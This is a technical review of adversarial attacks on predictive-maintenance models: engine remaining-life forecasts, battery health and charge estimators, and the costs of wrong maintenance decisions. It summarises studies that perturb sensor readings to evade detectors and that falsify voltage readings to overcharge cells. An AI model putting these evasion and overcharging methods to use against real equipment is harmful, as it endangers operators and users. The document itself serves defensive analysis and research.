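For engine 4, the CNN predicted 132 hours of remaining life without an attack, 97 under the one-step attack and 78 under the repeated one. A common convention in tests on this dataset treats a forecast below 25 cycles as urgent and one above 60 as safe, so a planner who applied those limits to the forecast alone would leave engine 4 in service in all three cases, despite the large errors. The result for engine 17 is more worrying because the GRU's forecast stayed nearly level for 104 cycles under the one-step attack and 129 under the repeated one before it started to fall, which could persuade an engineer that the engine needed no maintenance.

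Whether this kind of attack raises or lowers a forecast depends on the error the model was already making. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\,(f(x)-y)^2=2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla_x f(x).$$

When the forecast $f(x)$ is slightly too low, the factor in brackets is negative and the attack lowers the forecast further, and when it is slightly too high, the attack raises it. Also in 2020, Zhou, Canady and colleagues defined separate attacks for raising the forecast, lowering it and making it as wrong as possible (*Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*). They noted that overestimates and underestimates can have very different consequences.

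Mode and Hoque's perturbations also worked on networks they weren't computed for. Those computed on the CNN with the repeated method raised the GRU's error to 24.1 cycles, compared with 31.5 for an attack computed on the GRU itself. Attacks transferred between the LSTM and the GRU produced errors of about 19 cycles. However, all three networks were trained on the same public dataset. An outsider attacking an airline's model would probably have to train a substitute on other data, and the attack might then transfer less well.

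### Whether a limit of 0.3 is small

Mode and Hoque describe their readings as normalised but do not give the endpoints of the scale. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) reused Mode and Hoque's LSTM and GRU models and scaled every sensor from 0 to 1. On that scale, a limit of 0.3 lets the attacker move a reading by up to 30% of the sensor's full range in the data, which covers engines from new to failing.

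A limit of 0.3 on changes to a normalised sensor reading is large. Suppose that a reading rises steadily from 0.1 in a new engine to 0.9 when the engine fails 200 cycles later. It rises by 0.004 per cycle, so a change of 0.3 is equivalent to 75 cycles of wear. Any sensible forecaster, including an engineer reading a chart, would change the forecast by about that much. The example is rough, because real sensors are noisy and wear often speeds up towards the end, but it suggests that an error of 30 or 40 cycles at this limit need not be a sign of anything odd about neural networks.

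Much smaller changes give better evidence of fragility. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, Yan, Yang and Qiu (2021) attacked a CNN on another C-MAPSS dataset and measured perturbations in standard deviations of each sensor's readings. PHM stands for prognostics and health management, the field that includes RUL forecasting.

| Perturbation limit, in standard deviations | Mean squared error | RMSE, in cycles |
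|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 15.6 |
| 0.025 | 421 | 20.5 |
| 0.045 | 877 | 29.6 |
| 0.065 | 1,504 | 38.8 |

They emphasise that the smallest perturbation raised the mean squared error by 73%, which is a 32% rise in the root mean squared error, measured in cycles. The last row is more striking because a perturbation of 0.065 standard deviations led to an error of 39 cycles, as large as the worst in Mode and Hoque's tests. A sensor's standard deviation can't exceed half its range, so that perturbation was at most about 3% of the range, roughly a ninth of Mode and Hoque's limit. The models and engines differed, so the comparison is loose, but changes this small shouldn't cause such a large error in a good forecasting model.

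The GE Research team also attacked a fault detector for a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements. The detector predicts the next readings from the previous 120 and raises an alarm if the real ones differ too much. The attack made normal operation look faulty and faults look normal. It cut the detector's AUC from 94% to 88% with a limit of 0.00025, and to 62% with a limit of 0.035. Guessing would give 50%. Yan and colleagues call both cases real-world applications, although both datasets come from simulators.

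### One pattern for every engine

Computing a new perturbation for every window takes computing power and constant access to the readings. Basak and colleagues avoided this by computing a single pattern $U$, with one number for each of the 14 sensors at each of the 80 positions in the window, and adding it to every window from every engine. They wanted forecasts at least 10% too high for 99% of windows:

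$$\|U\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad \Pr\big[f(X+U)>1.1\,Y\big]\ge 0.99 ,$$

where $X$ is a window and $Y$ its true remaining life. They start with a pattern of zeros and go through the training windows one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't raise a window's forecast far enough, the program finds the smallest extra change along the gradient that does, adds it to the pattern and clips the result to the limit. It makes up to three passes through the data.

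With changes limited to 0.01, the share of LSTM forecasts that were at least 10% too high rose from 28% to 87%, and the average error rose from 15% of the true remaining life to 48%. For the GRU, the share rose from 21% to 82%. A pattern computed on one network worked almost as well on the other. A change of 0.01 corresponds to only 2.5 cycles of wear in the example of the steadily rising sensor, so Basak and colleagues' result is better evidence of fragility than Mode and Hoque's. Basak and colleagues' definition of success is lenient near the end of an engine's life, since an overestimate of two cycles is enough when the true value is 20. They argue that even a small overestimate is dangerous at that stage.

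Applying the pattern to a live engine would be harder than adding it to stored data. A new reading enters the window at the last position, moves back one place each cycle and drops out 80 cycles later. An attacker on the data bus can change it only once, as it passes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) describes this kind of attack, with one false addition per reading. The same addition appears in every window that contains the reading, so a change that fits one window won't fit the next unless the pattern has the same value at every position. To add the full pattern to every overlapping window, the attacker would need access to the computer that assembles the windows. This difficulty doesn't arise if the system makes only one forecast per batch of new readings and each batch fills the window.

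### Lowering a forecast and raising one

In 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted their own version of the single pattern to an LSTM. It shifted forecasts on FD001 by an average of 65 cycles. As a result, the forecasts for 70% of windows from healthy engines (those with more than 60 cycles left) indicated a need for immediate maintenance.

Raising forecasts was much harder than lowering them. With a perturbation computed separately for each window, the median shift was 67 cycles downwards but only 8.8 upwards. This is probably partly because Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model on values capped at 125 cycles, so a healthy engine's forecast starts near the top of the scale and has far more room to fall than to rise. The attack could still make an engine with fewer than 25 cycles left appear to need no action in 22% of windows. False alarms are therefore easier to cause in this model,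 although needless maintenance costs far less than losing an engine.

The single pattern did much less damage on FD004, a C-MAPSS dataset with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault. It raised the model's error from 14.9 cycles to 19.5 and caused false alarms in only 5% of healthy windows, compared with 70% on FD001. One fixed pattern may work poorly across such varied conditions, and a pattern computed for each condition might be more effective. Because the same kind of attack had such different effects on two datasets from the same simulator, results from FD001 alone are a poor guide to the risk for a fleet that flies in many conditions.

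### Attacks computed as the data arrive

Another approach is to compute perturbations in real time but attack only occasionally. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a short buffer of recent readings and the weights of a CNN that forecasts household electricity use. At each step, the attacker's program perturbs the input only if the model's prediction interval is wide compared with recent ones. It attacks fewer than 10% of steps.

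At those steps, the error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an earlier attack by Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024), which was applied to a similar share of steps without choosing the moment. The figure compares two attacks, so it doesn't show how much the error grew from its normal level. INTARG's explanation of why the method works also mistakes a wide interval for a sign of high confidence, when it normally indicates low confidence. The program therefore attacks when the forecast is least certain, often at peak demand. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues don't report the error at the same moments without an attack, so part of the advantage may come from choosing moments that are hard to forecast anyway.

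Their attack was also harder to detect. With the one-step method and a limit of 0.05, a detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.37 to 0.17. The result matters for machines because an attacker can work from a short, moving record. But an electricity forecast covers the next minute, so one false input can affect it at once. An engine's RUL changes slowly, so an isolated false forecast will have little effect if a planner waits for the next one before acting.

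### What counts as unnoticeable in sensor data

Basak et al. and Yan et al. both argue that their attacks are stealthy by showing plots in which the original and altered readings are hard to tell apart. Visual similarity is a suitable test for photographs, but hardly anyone looks at raw engine readings. To go unnoticed, altered readings have to fit the rest of the data.

Sensors in the same part of an engine tend to move together, as Zhou, Canady and colleagues point out. An attacker who alters three sensors leaves the others as evidence, while altering all of them consistently takes wider access and some knowledge of the engine. Suppose that two normalised temperatures usually agree to within random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Changing one of them by 0.3 puts it 15 standard deviations out, and even a simple comparison would catch it. A change of 0.01 is only half a standard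 deviation and disappears in the noise of a single reading. But if the change is constant for 80 cycles and the noise is independent each time, the noise in the average shrinks to

$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{80}}\approx 0.0022 ,$$

and the change stands out at about 4.5 standard deviations. A pattern that goes up in some cycles and down in others would partly cancel and be harder to find this way.

Forecasts can also be checked against earlier ones. An engine's remaining life falls by about one cycle for each cycle it runs and doesn't rise without a repair, so a physical consistency check would flag a sudden drop of 65 cycles. An attacker can avoid a sudden drop by changing the readings gradually, but that requires longer access.

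Real sensors also drift and fail, which makes this harder to judge. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) added simulated faults to four sets of real data, including records from a wind turbine. The faults included noise, stuck sensors, missing readings and drift of up to 0.75 standard deviations, which is 30 times the smallest change that Yan and colleagues used on engines. Forecasting models that were accurate on clean data could get much worse under these faults. The faults were deliberately severe, and their sizes aren't estimates of what happens in the field. But an operator whose sensors drift even a fraction as much can't treat every small inconsistency as an attack, which makes real attacks somewhat harder to detect. The operator also has reason to reduce the model's sensitivity to such errors even if nobody attacks it.

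### From simulated engines to real fleets

C-MAPSS is popular partly because it contains many complete failures. These are scarce in real records because operators try to service machines before they break. Arunkumar and colleagues also used real data from an air compressor on the Porto metro, but their test record covers one unit and two failures, far too few to estimate how often an attack would succeed across a fleet.

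Hard disks fail relatively often and are cheap enough to run until they fail, so real failure records exist for them. Krishan and colleagues used ten years of these records to extend their attacks from electricity data to a model that predicts disk failures. Their evidence goes beyond simulated wear, but they still altered stored data and knew the model's weights.

None of these studies altered the readings of a working machine or recorded what a maintenance team did with the false forecast. They provide good evidence that tiny changes to sensor data can cause large errors in some forecasting models, but very little evidence of how often those errors would lead an airline to ground a sound engine or keep flying a worn one. A falsely reassuring forecast would be harder to catch than a false alarm because, as with a tumour removed from a scan, nobody would have a reason to check further.

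## False sensor data and battery health estimates

A battery's state of health (SOH), like an engine's remaining life, is hard to judge from raw sensor readings. Unlike remaining life, SOH can be measured today. A technician fully charges the battery, discharges it under controlled conditions and records how much charge comes out. This test interrupts normal use, so operators run it rarely and rely on estimates in between. An attacker who alters the sensor readings can distort those estimates, and the consequences usually take months to appear. False readings can also cause harm within hours if they make a charger overcharge the battery.

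### How a network estimates health

The simplest estimate of a battery's capacity divides the energy that goes in by the resulting rise in its state of charge (SOC). Suppose a car's sensors measure 25.5 kWh going in while the battery charges from 30% to 80%, judging by its voltage at rest. That is half the capacity, so the total is 51 kWh. Everyday use rarely gives such clean data. Many charges are short, the battery seldom rests long enough for its voltage to settle, and cold raises its resistance, which changes the voltage at any given current.

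A neural network learns the relation from examples instead. Each example pairs voltage, current and temperature readings with the SOH measured by a full test at about the same time. Some networks receive a few summary numbers, such as how long the voltage takes to rise from one level to another. Others receive a window of readings from recent cycles, as the engine models do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Mathematical Modelling for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) explains that this history helps because two cells with the same capacity today may age differently if their past temperatures and charging rates differed. The review also warns that published errors may be too low when researchers test a network on the cells it was trained on.

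*Lithium ion battery state of health estimation* (2026) gives a recent example of how accurately models ordinarily estimate battery health. Its model had an RMSE of 1.17 percentage points in the laboratory and 2.00 on data from 260 electric vehicles in service. The vehicle figure is less certain because the reference values were themselves estimates.

### What a six-point error does

Take a pack that held 60 kWh when new and holds 51 kWh now. Its SOH is

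$$\frac{51}{60}\times100\%=85\% .$$

If the operator retires packs at 80%, a common limit, an attack that lowers the estimate by six points, from 85% to 79%, causes the operator to scrap a usable pack. Raising the estimate by six points to 91% would not change the decision for this pack. However, the same increase would make a worn pack that holds only 45.6 kWh, or 76%, appear to be at 82%, so the operator would keep it in service.

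Ordinary errors can have the same effect near the limit. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a pack at 85% will appear to be below 80% in about 0.6% of estimates, but a pack at 81% will do so in about 31%. A careful operator will therefore run a full capacity test before scrapping any pack, which will also expose an attack if the test equipment uses its own sensors. The operator doesn't have that reason to test the worn pack that appears to be at 82%.

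An overestimate also affects the charge gauge, because the battery management system (BMS) uses the capacity estimate to calculate the remaining charge. If the BMS estimates the worn pack's capacity at 49.2 kWh instead of 45.6 kWh, the gauge will still show 3.6 kWh, or about 7%, when the pack is empty, unless the BMS detects the falling voltage and corrects the reading.

As with engines, a large error does not necessarily mean that the network is fragile. Even in the simple calculation above, a current reading that is 7% too low reduces the 51 kWh figure to 47.4 kWh and the SOH to 79%.

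### Changing the slow part of the voltage

Min and colleagues tested transfer attacks on a battery's voltage signal. They trained seven networks of different designs, computed perturbations on each one and tried them on the other six, which gave 42 source-target pairs. Their data were 24,210 voltage sequences from a type of small cylindrical LG cell, recorded at 0 °C under four standard driving patterns.

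Min and colleagues base their method on the difference between the slow and fast components of a voltage signal. The slow components give the signal its overall shape, which changes as the battery ages, while the fast ones are mostly noise. They found that standard attacks such as PGD mainly change the fast components. These changes may exploit peculiarities of one network and fail on another. But any network that estimates health accurately has to use the slow components, so changes to them are more likely to transfer to other networks.

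The attack pushes the slow components towards those of a battery at another stage of life. When the researchers changed each component separately, the signal developed odd bumps. They therefore worked with the products of all pairs of components,

$$\mathcal A=a\,a^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the list of slow components. This preserves the relations between them and keeps the overall shape plausible. The result is partly a forgery, since the signal takes on some real features of a newer or older battery, much as an altered CT scan can show a realistic tumour.

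The networks sorted batteries into three stages of life, and Min and colleagues measured each network's performance with an F1 score averaged over the stages. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing scores about a third. Without an attack, every network scored at least 0.9995. The table shows scores when the attacker's goal was any wrong stage rather than a specific one.

| Perturbation computed on | Network attacked | PGD | Slow-component attack |
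|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | LSTM | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| LSTM | GRU | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Convolutional network | Simple feed-forward network | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 42 pairs | | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The new attack's main advantage is consistency. PGD barely affected the feed-forward network in the third row. The LSTM and GRU are similar designs, though, and PGD made each of them wrong almost every time when the attacker used the other. An attacker who guesses the type of network correctly may therefore do more damage with the older PGD. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong stage, the new attack's average was again 0.54, against 0.62 for the best of the four older methods.

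Min and colleagues warn that making a healthy battery appear degraded leads to misdiagnosis and unnecessary maintenance, and that making a degraded battery appear normal may cause an accident. Their results provide more evidence about the first harm than the second. The attack worked best between the first two stages, which meet at an SOH of 94.37%. No method had much success making the third stage look like the first, or the first like the third, because the signals differ too much for a limited perturbation to hide. The third stage covers only batteries between 88.33% and 80%, so the experiment included none past the usual retirement point.

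The near-perfect scores before the attack also warrant caution because the researchers divided the sequences, not the batteries, between training and testing, so some test sequences may closely resemble training ones. As in the engine studies, the attacker's networks and the target networks learned from the same dataset, which its creators had published for estimating SOC. Min and colleagues plan further tests across datasets.

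Three of the four detectors trained to tell altered signals from genuine ones were right about 60% of the time or less, compared with 50% for guessing. The fourth, a feed-forward network, did better. But a battery management system (BMS) can also compare the voltage with the current, which this attack leaves unchanged.

### An agent that alters voltage and current together

When a battery delivers more current, its voltage drops at once by roughly

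$$\Delta V=R\,\Delta I,$$

where $R$ is its internal resistance. In a cell with a resistance of 0.02 ohms, an extra 10 amperes lowers the voltage by 0.2 volts. An attacker who changes only one of the two readings breaks this relation.

ReLASA, a program from Lin Mingqiang's group at the Fujian Institute of Research on the Structure of Matter, changes both. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Reveals Stealthy Risks in Battery Health Estimation* (2026) describes it as an agent that learns by trial and error, making small changes to the readings based on how the SOH estimate moves, how the detectors respond and how far the battery has aged. Its training balances a larger shift in the estimate against the risk of detection and the need to keep the readings physically possible.

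The group checked the altered readings in five ways. The first two checks compared them with predictions from an LSTM and from a Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. A large difference would be suspicious. The third used the Hellinger distance, a statistical measure, to compare the overall distribution of altered readings with the normal one. The last two tested whether the readings obeyed Ohm's law and whether voltage and current changed together as expected.

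Lin's group tested the agent against four types of network, using a public battery dataset from MIT and data from the group's own cell tests. The agent reliably shifted the estimated course of ageing while keeping its detector scores low. It also adapted to different networks better than PGD and an attack based on a generative model. The academy's account gives no error figures, so it doesn't show whether the shifts would reach six points. The agent learned from the detectors' responses, so its low scores are weaker evidence that it would evade a detector it hadn't learned from.

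A sudden change in a battery health estimate would look suspicious, as it would in an engine forecast. Batteries age so slowly that an attacker making gradual changes would need access to the sensors for weeks or months.

### Health models trained to resist attacks

A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University tested a defence. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training defense strategy for lithium-ion batteries state of health estimation*, attacked a convolutional network with several versions of PGD, some of which steered the estimate towards a chosen value. The attacks raised the RMSE to as much as 11.4 times its normal level. The researchers then trained the network on adversarial examples, which cut the largest error under attack to 15% of the undefended network's. If both figures refer to the same attack, the remaining error is

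$$11.4\times0.15\approx1.7$$

times the undefended network's normal error.

On batteries with a different chemistry, the attack raised the defended network's RMSE about fivefold, from 0.303% to 1.53%, which is still below the ordinary error of 2.00 points on the vehicle fleet. An error of 1.53 points would not push the estimate for the 85% pack below 80%, although individual errors can be larger than the RMSE.

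These results are for PGD attacks. Adversarial training may work less well against changes that imitate real ageing, because a network trained to ignore them might also miss genuine wear. Adversarial training also relies on sound training data. In *Adversarial defense for battery state-of-health prediction models*, Mohammadi and Sohn (2025) study the case where an attacker has poisoned that data with false examples, which they create using the fast gradient sign method.

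### Hiding the true state of charge

SOC changes within minutes, so a false value can affect how people use a battery the same day. The BMS starts from a known SOC and subtracts the charge that flows out:

$$\mathrm{SOC}(t)=\mathrm{SOC}(0)-\frac{1}{Q}\int_0^t I(s)\,ds ,$$

where $Q$ is the capacity and $I$ the current, which is negative during charging. A small constant error adds up. In a cell of 4 ampere-hours, a current reading that is wrong by 0.1 amperes puts the SOC off by 10 percentage points after four hours. Many systems therefore use a Kalman filter to correct the running total with the measured voltage.

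An attacker who can alter both the voltage and current readings can still mislead a Kalman filter. In *Dataset of noise signals generated by smart attackers*, Selim, Mo and Pota (2024) simulated disturbances of a few millivolts and milliamperes that distorted the filter's estimates of both SOC and SOH. A Kalman filter is not a neural network, so replacing deep learning with a conventional estimator would not by itself solve the problem.

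*Exploring Adversarial Threat Models in Cyber Physical Battery Systems* (Padisala, Vyas and Dey, Penn State, 2024) tested a similar idea on commercial cells. The attacker changes the actual current through the battery and falsifies the voltage reading to hide the effect. The researchers chose the current by balancing how closely the battery follows the attacker's plan against the extra current needed, since a large current could trigger a protection mechanism.

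In two tests, the user wanted to charge the cell from 20% to 50%, but the attack charged it to 80%. In two others, the user wanted to discharge it from 80% to 50%, but the attack discharged it to 20%. The voltage reported to the user stayed close to the voltage the user would have expected, with an RMS difference of about 0.038 volts in one test. The researchers' own battery model had a larger error, 0.048 volts, so a monitor based on a similar model might not detect the attack. The temperature differed by less than 1 °C from a run without an attack. The attack also worked on a cell from another manufacturer.

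Padisala and colleagues use "overcharging" to mean charging beyond the user's target. A lithium-ion cell at 80% is not dangerously full. They loaded the altered current into laboratory equipment in advance rather than breaking into a working BMS. The experiment shows that an attacker with a good model of the battery could hide an SOC error of 30 percentage points, but it doesn't show that the attacker could cause a fire.

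False readings may also harm whatever depends on the battery. In *Invisible Manipulation*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2024) studied a battery that supplies a small local power grid. They trained an agent to add small errors to the voltage and current readings, gradually enough to pass the control centre's checks. In their example, the control centre estimates that the battery is 90% full at 6 pm and 45% full at midnight, when the true figures are 70% and 20%. The grid then runs out of power during the night. They tested the method on a detailed real-time simulator, not on a working grid.

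### From a false voltage to a ruined cell

A charger normally supplies a constant current until a lithium-ion cell reaches its maximum voltage, often 4.2 volts. It then holds the voltage there while the current falls. If the voltage reading is lower than the true voltage, the charger continues at full current for too long. *Koopman Operator-based Detection-Isolation of Cyberattack* (2024) simulated this by giving a vehicle's charging controller a false voltage for 15 minutes, and the battery overcharged. A detector reacted at the start and end of the attack.

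In *Assault and Battery*, Szakály, Köhler and colleagues (2023) used radio interference to make a commercial charger misread the voltage of a real cell. The attack needed no access to the charger's software. The charger registered 4.2 volts while the cell rose to about 5.3. After roughly two hours, the cell had heated to about 80 °C and its voltage suddenly fell to zero. The cell was permanently ruined, but the researchers reported no fire. A second, smaller cell reached 5.5 volts and bulged slightly but kept about its normal capacity.

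The charger's protections against overcharging and excess voltage did not save the first cell. The researchers placed the antenna directly beneath the charger, a model commonly used for drone batteries, and connected bare cells without a vehicle's battery management system. In a separate test, interference raised the charging current of a different charger. The effect was large from one metre away, smaller from two and slight from five. Szakály and colleagues note that an attacker could change the interference gradually to avoid triggering detectors of sudden jumps.

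Milder overcharging damages a battery slowly. Sripad, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerabilities of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks*, simulated an attack that overcharged each cell by 0.4 volts for an hour after charging. A new pack fell to 80% of its original capacity in about 200 days. Overcharging also makes metallic lithium build up on one electrode, which can eventually cause an internal short circuit and a fire. An accurate SOH estimate would reveal the loss of capacity long before 200 days, but an attacker who also falsified the estimate could let the damage continue.

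### The protections in between

A wrong state-of-health estimate can keep a worn pack in service, and if the battery management system uses it to set charging limits, it may allow faster charging than an aged battery can safely take. The estimate doesn't itself raise the battery's voltage, current or temperature, so a fire would follow only if the battery then failed or overheated in a way that the other protections didn't stop. A false voltage or temperature reading is more dangerous because some of those protections rely on it.

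The first four rows below follow Padisala and colleagues' description of typical systems. The last describes an extra circuit that only some packs have.

| Danger | Protection | Whether false readings can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much current | Fuse or electronic switch | Usually not, but a permitted current can overcharge a battery if it flows for too long |
| Voltage too high | Limit in the BMS software | Yes |
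| Temperature too high | Limit in the BMS software | Yes |
| SOC too high or too low | Calculation in the BMS software | Yes |
| Voltage too high | Separate circuit with its own fuse | Only if the attacker also fools that circuit |

The chip maker TI publishes a design for such a circuit, intended for power tools, storage batteries and electric bikes. It works independently of the main monitor and can blow a one-time fuse that permanently disconnects the pack. A newer design, from TI (2024), independently protects against excess voltage and excess temperature. Neither depends on the SOH estimate or on the main monitor's readings. However, anyone who made the separate circuit read too high could permanently disable a healthy pack.

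Electric cars also have contactors, heavy switches that disconnect the battery when the BMS finds a fault. Szakály and colleagues point out that every such protection needs its own measurements, which interference could distort too, but the attacker would then have to falsify the measurements of two systems at once.

The UN's regulation on electric vehicle safety already requires protection against overcharging, excess current and high temperature, as well as a warning if the battery management system (BMS) fails, according to *Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 20 & FMVSS No. 305* (2023), a presentation by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. NHTSA has since issued a US standard that sets performance requirements for vehicle batteries. A pack that passes an overcharge test with accurate sensors could still overcharge when the readings are false. NHTSA's *Battery Safety Initiative* lists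 BMS cybersecurity as a separate research subject, including attacks through charging equipment or a vehicle's wireless connections.

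## What a wrong prediction costs when nobody is hurt

Most wrong predictions about a battery or an engine injure nobody, but they still cost money. A model can miss a failure, so that a worn part runs until it breaks, or it can prompt a needless check, repair or replacement of a sound machine. Researchers have put prices on both mistakes, but only for ordinary wrong predictions. There appears to be no public case of a needless repair or a breakdown traced to an adversarial attack on a maintenance model, so the cost of an attack has to be inferred from the cost of ordinary errors.

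### What each mistake uses up

Unnecessary maintenance takes a mechanic's time and often a new part, and the operator earns nothing from the machine while it is in the workshop. For an airline, Mode and Hoque list lost flight time, wasted labour and resources, and the cost of the extra maintenance. If the mechanic replaces a part, the operator also loses the old part's remaining life.

A missed failure usually costs more than a false alarm. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance* (Ran, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis in which repairs after a failure normally cost three times as much as scheduled ones. A part that breaks in use can damage others, and the company must either stock spares for every possible failure or rely on suppliers who can deliver at once.

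Downtime is another cost. Mode and Hoque give the example of a car assembly line where one failed robot stops all the others. The survey quotes an average downtime cost of $138,000 an hour for data centres, and $4 million in lost sales from a 49-minute outage at Amazon in 2013. Both figures are old and neither concerns a factory, so they are a poor guide to what an hour of downtime costs a particular plant today.

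A wrong forecast can also cause downtime by delaying the order for a spare. *Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) charges a storage cost for each day a spare arrives too early and a larger cost for each day it arrives too late. Suppose a spare takes 20 days to arrive and the installed part has 20 days left, so the operator should order today. If a false forecast of 30 days delays the order by ten days, the machine will stand idle for ten days, even if the operator notices the mistake a week before the failure.

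### When to intervene

Let $p$ be the probability that a machine fails before the next chance to act, $c_i$ the cost of intervening now and $c_f$ the cost of a failure. Waiting costs $p\,c_f$ on average, so the operator should intervene when

$$p\,c_f>c_i,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c_i}{c_f}.$$

The truck maker Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017), published with the data for a 2016 forecasting contest, lists the cost of a needless check by a mechanic as 10 and that of a missed fault as 500, in unnamed units. Under this rule, the threshold is therefore 10/500, or 2%. A truck with a 3% chance of a fault should go to the workshop, although the mechanic will find nothing in 97 out of 100 such trucks. If a failure cost only three times as much as planned work, as in the survey's figure for repairs alone, the threshold would be 33%.

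With costs this unequal, the number of mistakes is a poor measure of a model. The winning entry made 551 mistakes on 16,000 test cases, while the third-placed entry made only 413. But the winner missed 9 faults, compared with 15 for the third-placed entry, so its total cost was lower, at 9,920 rather than 11,480.

### How a false probability changes the bill

An attack that shifts the model's probability costs the operator money only if it moves the probability across the threshold. The table uses Scania's costs and assumes that a check always finds a fault if there is one.

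| True probability of a fault | Model's probability | Right choice | Choice made | Extra cost, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | Wait | Check | 7.5 |
| 1.9% | 3.9% | Wait | Check | 0.5 |
| 3% | 1% | Check | Wait | 5 |
| 10% | 8% | Check | Check | 0 |
| 40% | 1% | Check | Wait | 190 |

The model is wrong by two percentage points in each of the first four rows, but the extra cost ranges from 0 to 7.5. At 10%, the truck is far enough above the threshold that the error doesn't change the decision. At 1.9%, the error changes the decision, but it adds little cost because the two choices were almost equally good.

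In general, a wrong decision costs $|p-c_i/c_f|\times c_f$ on average. A prediction error of size $s$ can reverse the decision only if $p$ lies within $s$ of the threshold $c_i/c_f$, so its average cost is at most $s\,c_f$. For an error of two percentage points, that limit is 10, the price of one check. The cost in the last row is so high because the model is wrong by 39 percentage points. Computed attacks can cause errors that large in a classifier, as happened with the linear image model.

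*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), which covers methods of inspecting structures without damaging them, gives an example in which waiting and repairing have similar expected costs. A repair costs 1 and a failure costs 800. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.94 and repairing 1.08, because even a repaired structure can fail. Raising the estimated probability of failure by less than two hundredths of a percentage point would change the choice from waiting to repairing, but the needless repair would add only 0.14 to the expected cost.

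### Why a replacement differs from a check

The simple rule works for checks, because the operator gains nothing from a check that finds no fault. It works less well for replacements. A worn part will need replacing soon anyway, so replacing it today mostly brings forward a cost the operator would have paid later.

In *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) criticize the simple rule of using $c_i/c_f$ as the threshold. They simulated 2,000 components to find the threshold with the lowest long-run cost. For every cost ratio they tried, this threshold was below $c_i/c_f$, so an operator who followed the rule would have replaced parts too late.

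Koutas and Straub derive a better rule for replacements. Write $c_p$ for the cost of a planned replacement, $c_c$ for the cost of one after a failure, $\Delta t$ for the time until the next decision and $c_\infty$ for the average cost of maintenance per unit of time over many parts. Leaving out a small correction, the operator should replace the part when

$$p>\frac{c_\infty\,\Delta t}{c_c-c_p}.$$

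The numerator is what the operator saves by keeping the part for one more interval, and the denominator is the extra cost of letting it fail.

Suppose a planned replacement costs 1, a failure costs 10, parts last 225 flights on average and the operator decides every ten flights. If the operator could replace every part just before it failed, $c_\infty$ would be about 1/225 per flight. Waiting ten flights then saves 0.044, so the threshold is 0.044/9, or about 0.5%, compared with 10% under the simple rule.

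The same reasoning gives the cost of replacing a part too early. If false readings cause the operator to replace a part with 45 flights left, the loss is about 45/225, or a fifth of the cost of a replacement. With 180 flights left, it is four fifths. The comparable loss from a failure in service is 9 replacements, so even the earliest needless replacement costs much less.

A six-point error can make a battery pack at 85% appear to be below the 80% retirement limit. If the pack ages evenly, it still has a quarter of its useful life left, so scrapping it wastes about a quarter of the price of a pack, plus labour, minus the resale value of the old one.

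In warranty claims and resale, an error can move money from one party to another without destroying anything. If a warranty promises a minimum capacity, a falsely low estimate can make the manufacturer pay for a pack that was still good enough, while a falsely high one can make the owner lose a valid claim. Someone who relies on a falsely high estimate when buying a used car pays too much, and the seller gains the same amount.

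### The scoring rule for engine forecasts

The standard contest score for engine forecasts also treats the two mistakes differently. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008), in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, described how they produced the C-MAPSS engine data for a forecasting competition that year. *CruiseBench* (2026), a newer test for engine forecasts, still uses the score they proposed. If $d$ is the predicted remaining life minus the true one, in cycles, the penalty for one engine is

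$$s=\begin{cases}e^{-d/13}-1 & \text{if } d<0 \text{ (the forecast is too low)},\\ e^{d/10}-1 & \text{if } d\ge 0 \text{ (the forecast is too high)}.\end{cases}$$

For an error of 20 cycles, the penalties are

$$e^{20/13}-1\approx3.7\ \text{(early maintenance)},\qquad e^{20/10}-1\approx6.4\ \text{(late maintenance)}.$$

*Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, penalises late forecasts more than early ones on the grounds that an early one leads only to premature replacement and financial loss, while a late one can lead to failure in flight. Given that reasoning, the difference is surprisingly small. A late error of 20 cycles counts about 1.7 times as much as an early one, whereas Scania counts a missed truck fault as equal to 50 needless checks. The maintenance contest described in PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) also penalised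 late predictions more than early ones.

The score depends only on the size and direction of the error, so it doesn't measure what the error costs. A forecast of 120 cycles for an engine with 100 left scores 6.4, and so does a forecast of 30 for an engine with 10 left. With the usual limit of 25 cycles for urgent work, the first error doesn't change the maintenance decision, but the second keeps a nearly worn-out engine in service.

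The exponential also lets one bad forecast outweigh hundreds of good ones. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) gives the winning total in the 2008 contest as 5,636, summed over 435 engines. A single forecast that is 100 cycles too high adds 22,025. An attacker who altered the readings of one engine could therefore ruin a model's score, although the airline would lose at most the value of one engine or, in the worst case, an aircraft. The contest's ranking also differed from a ranking by mean squared error, which was smaller for the tenth-placed entry than for the eighth and ninth.

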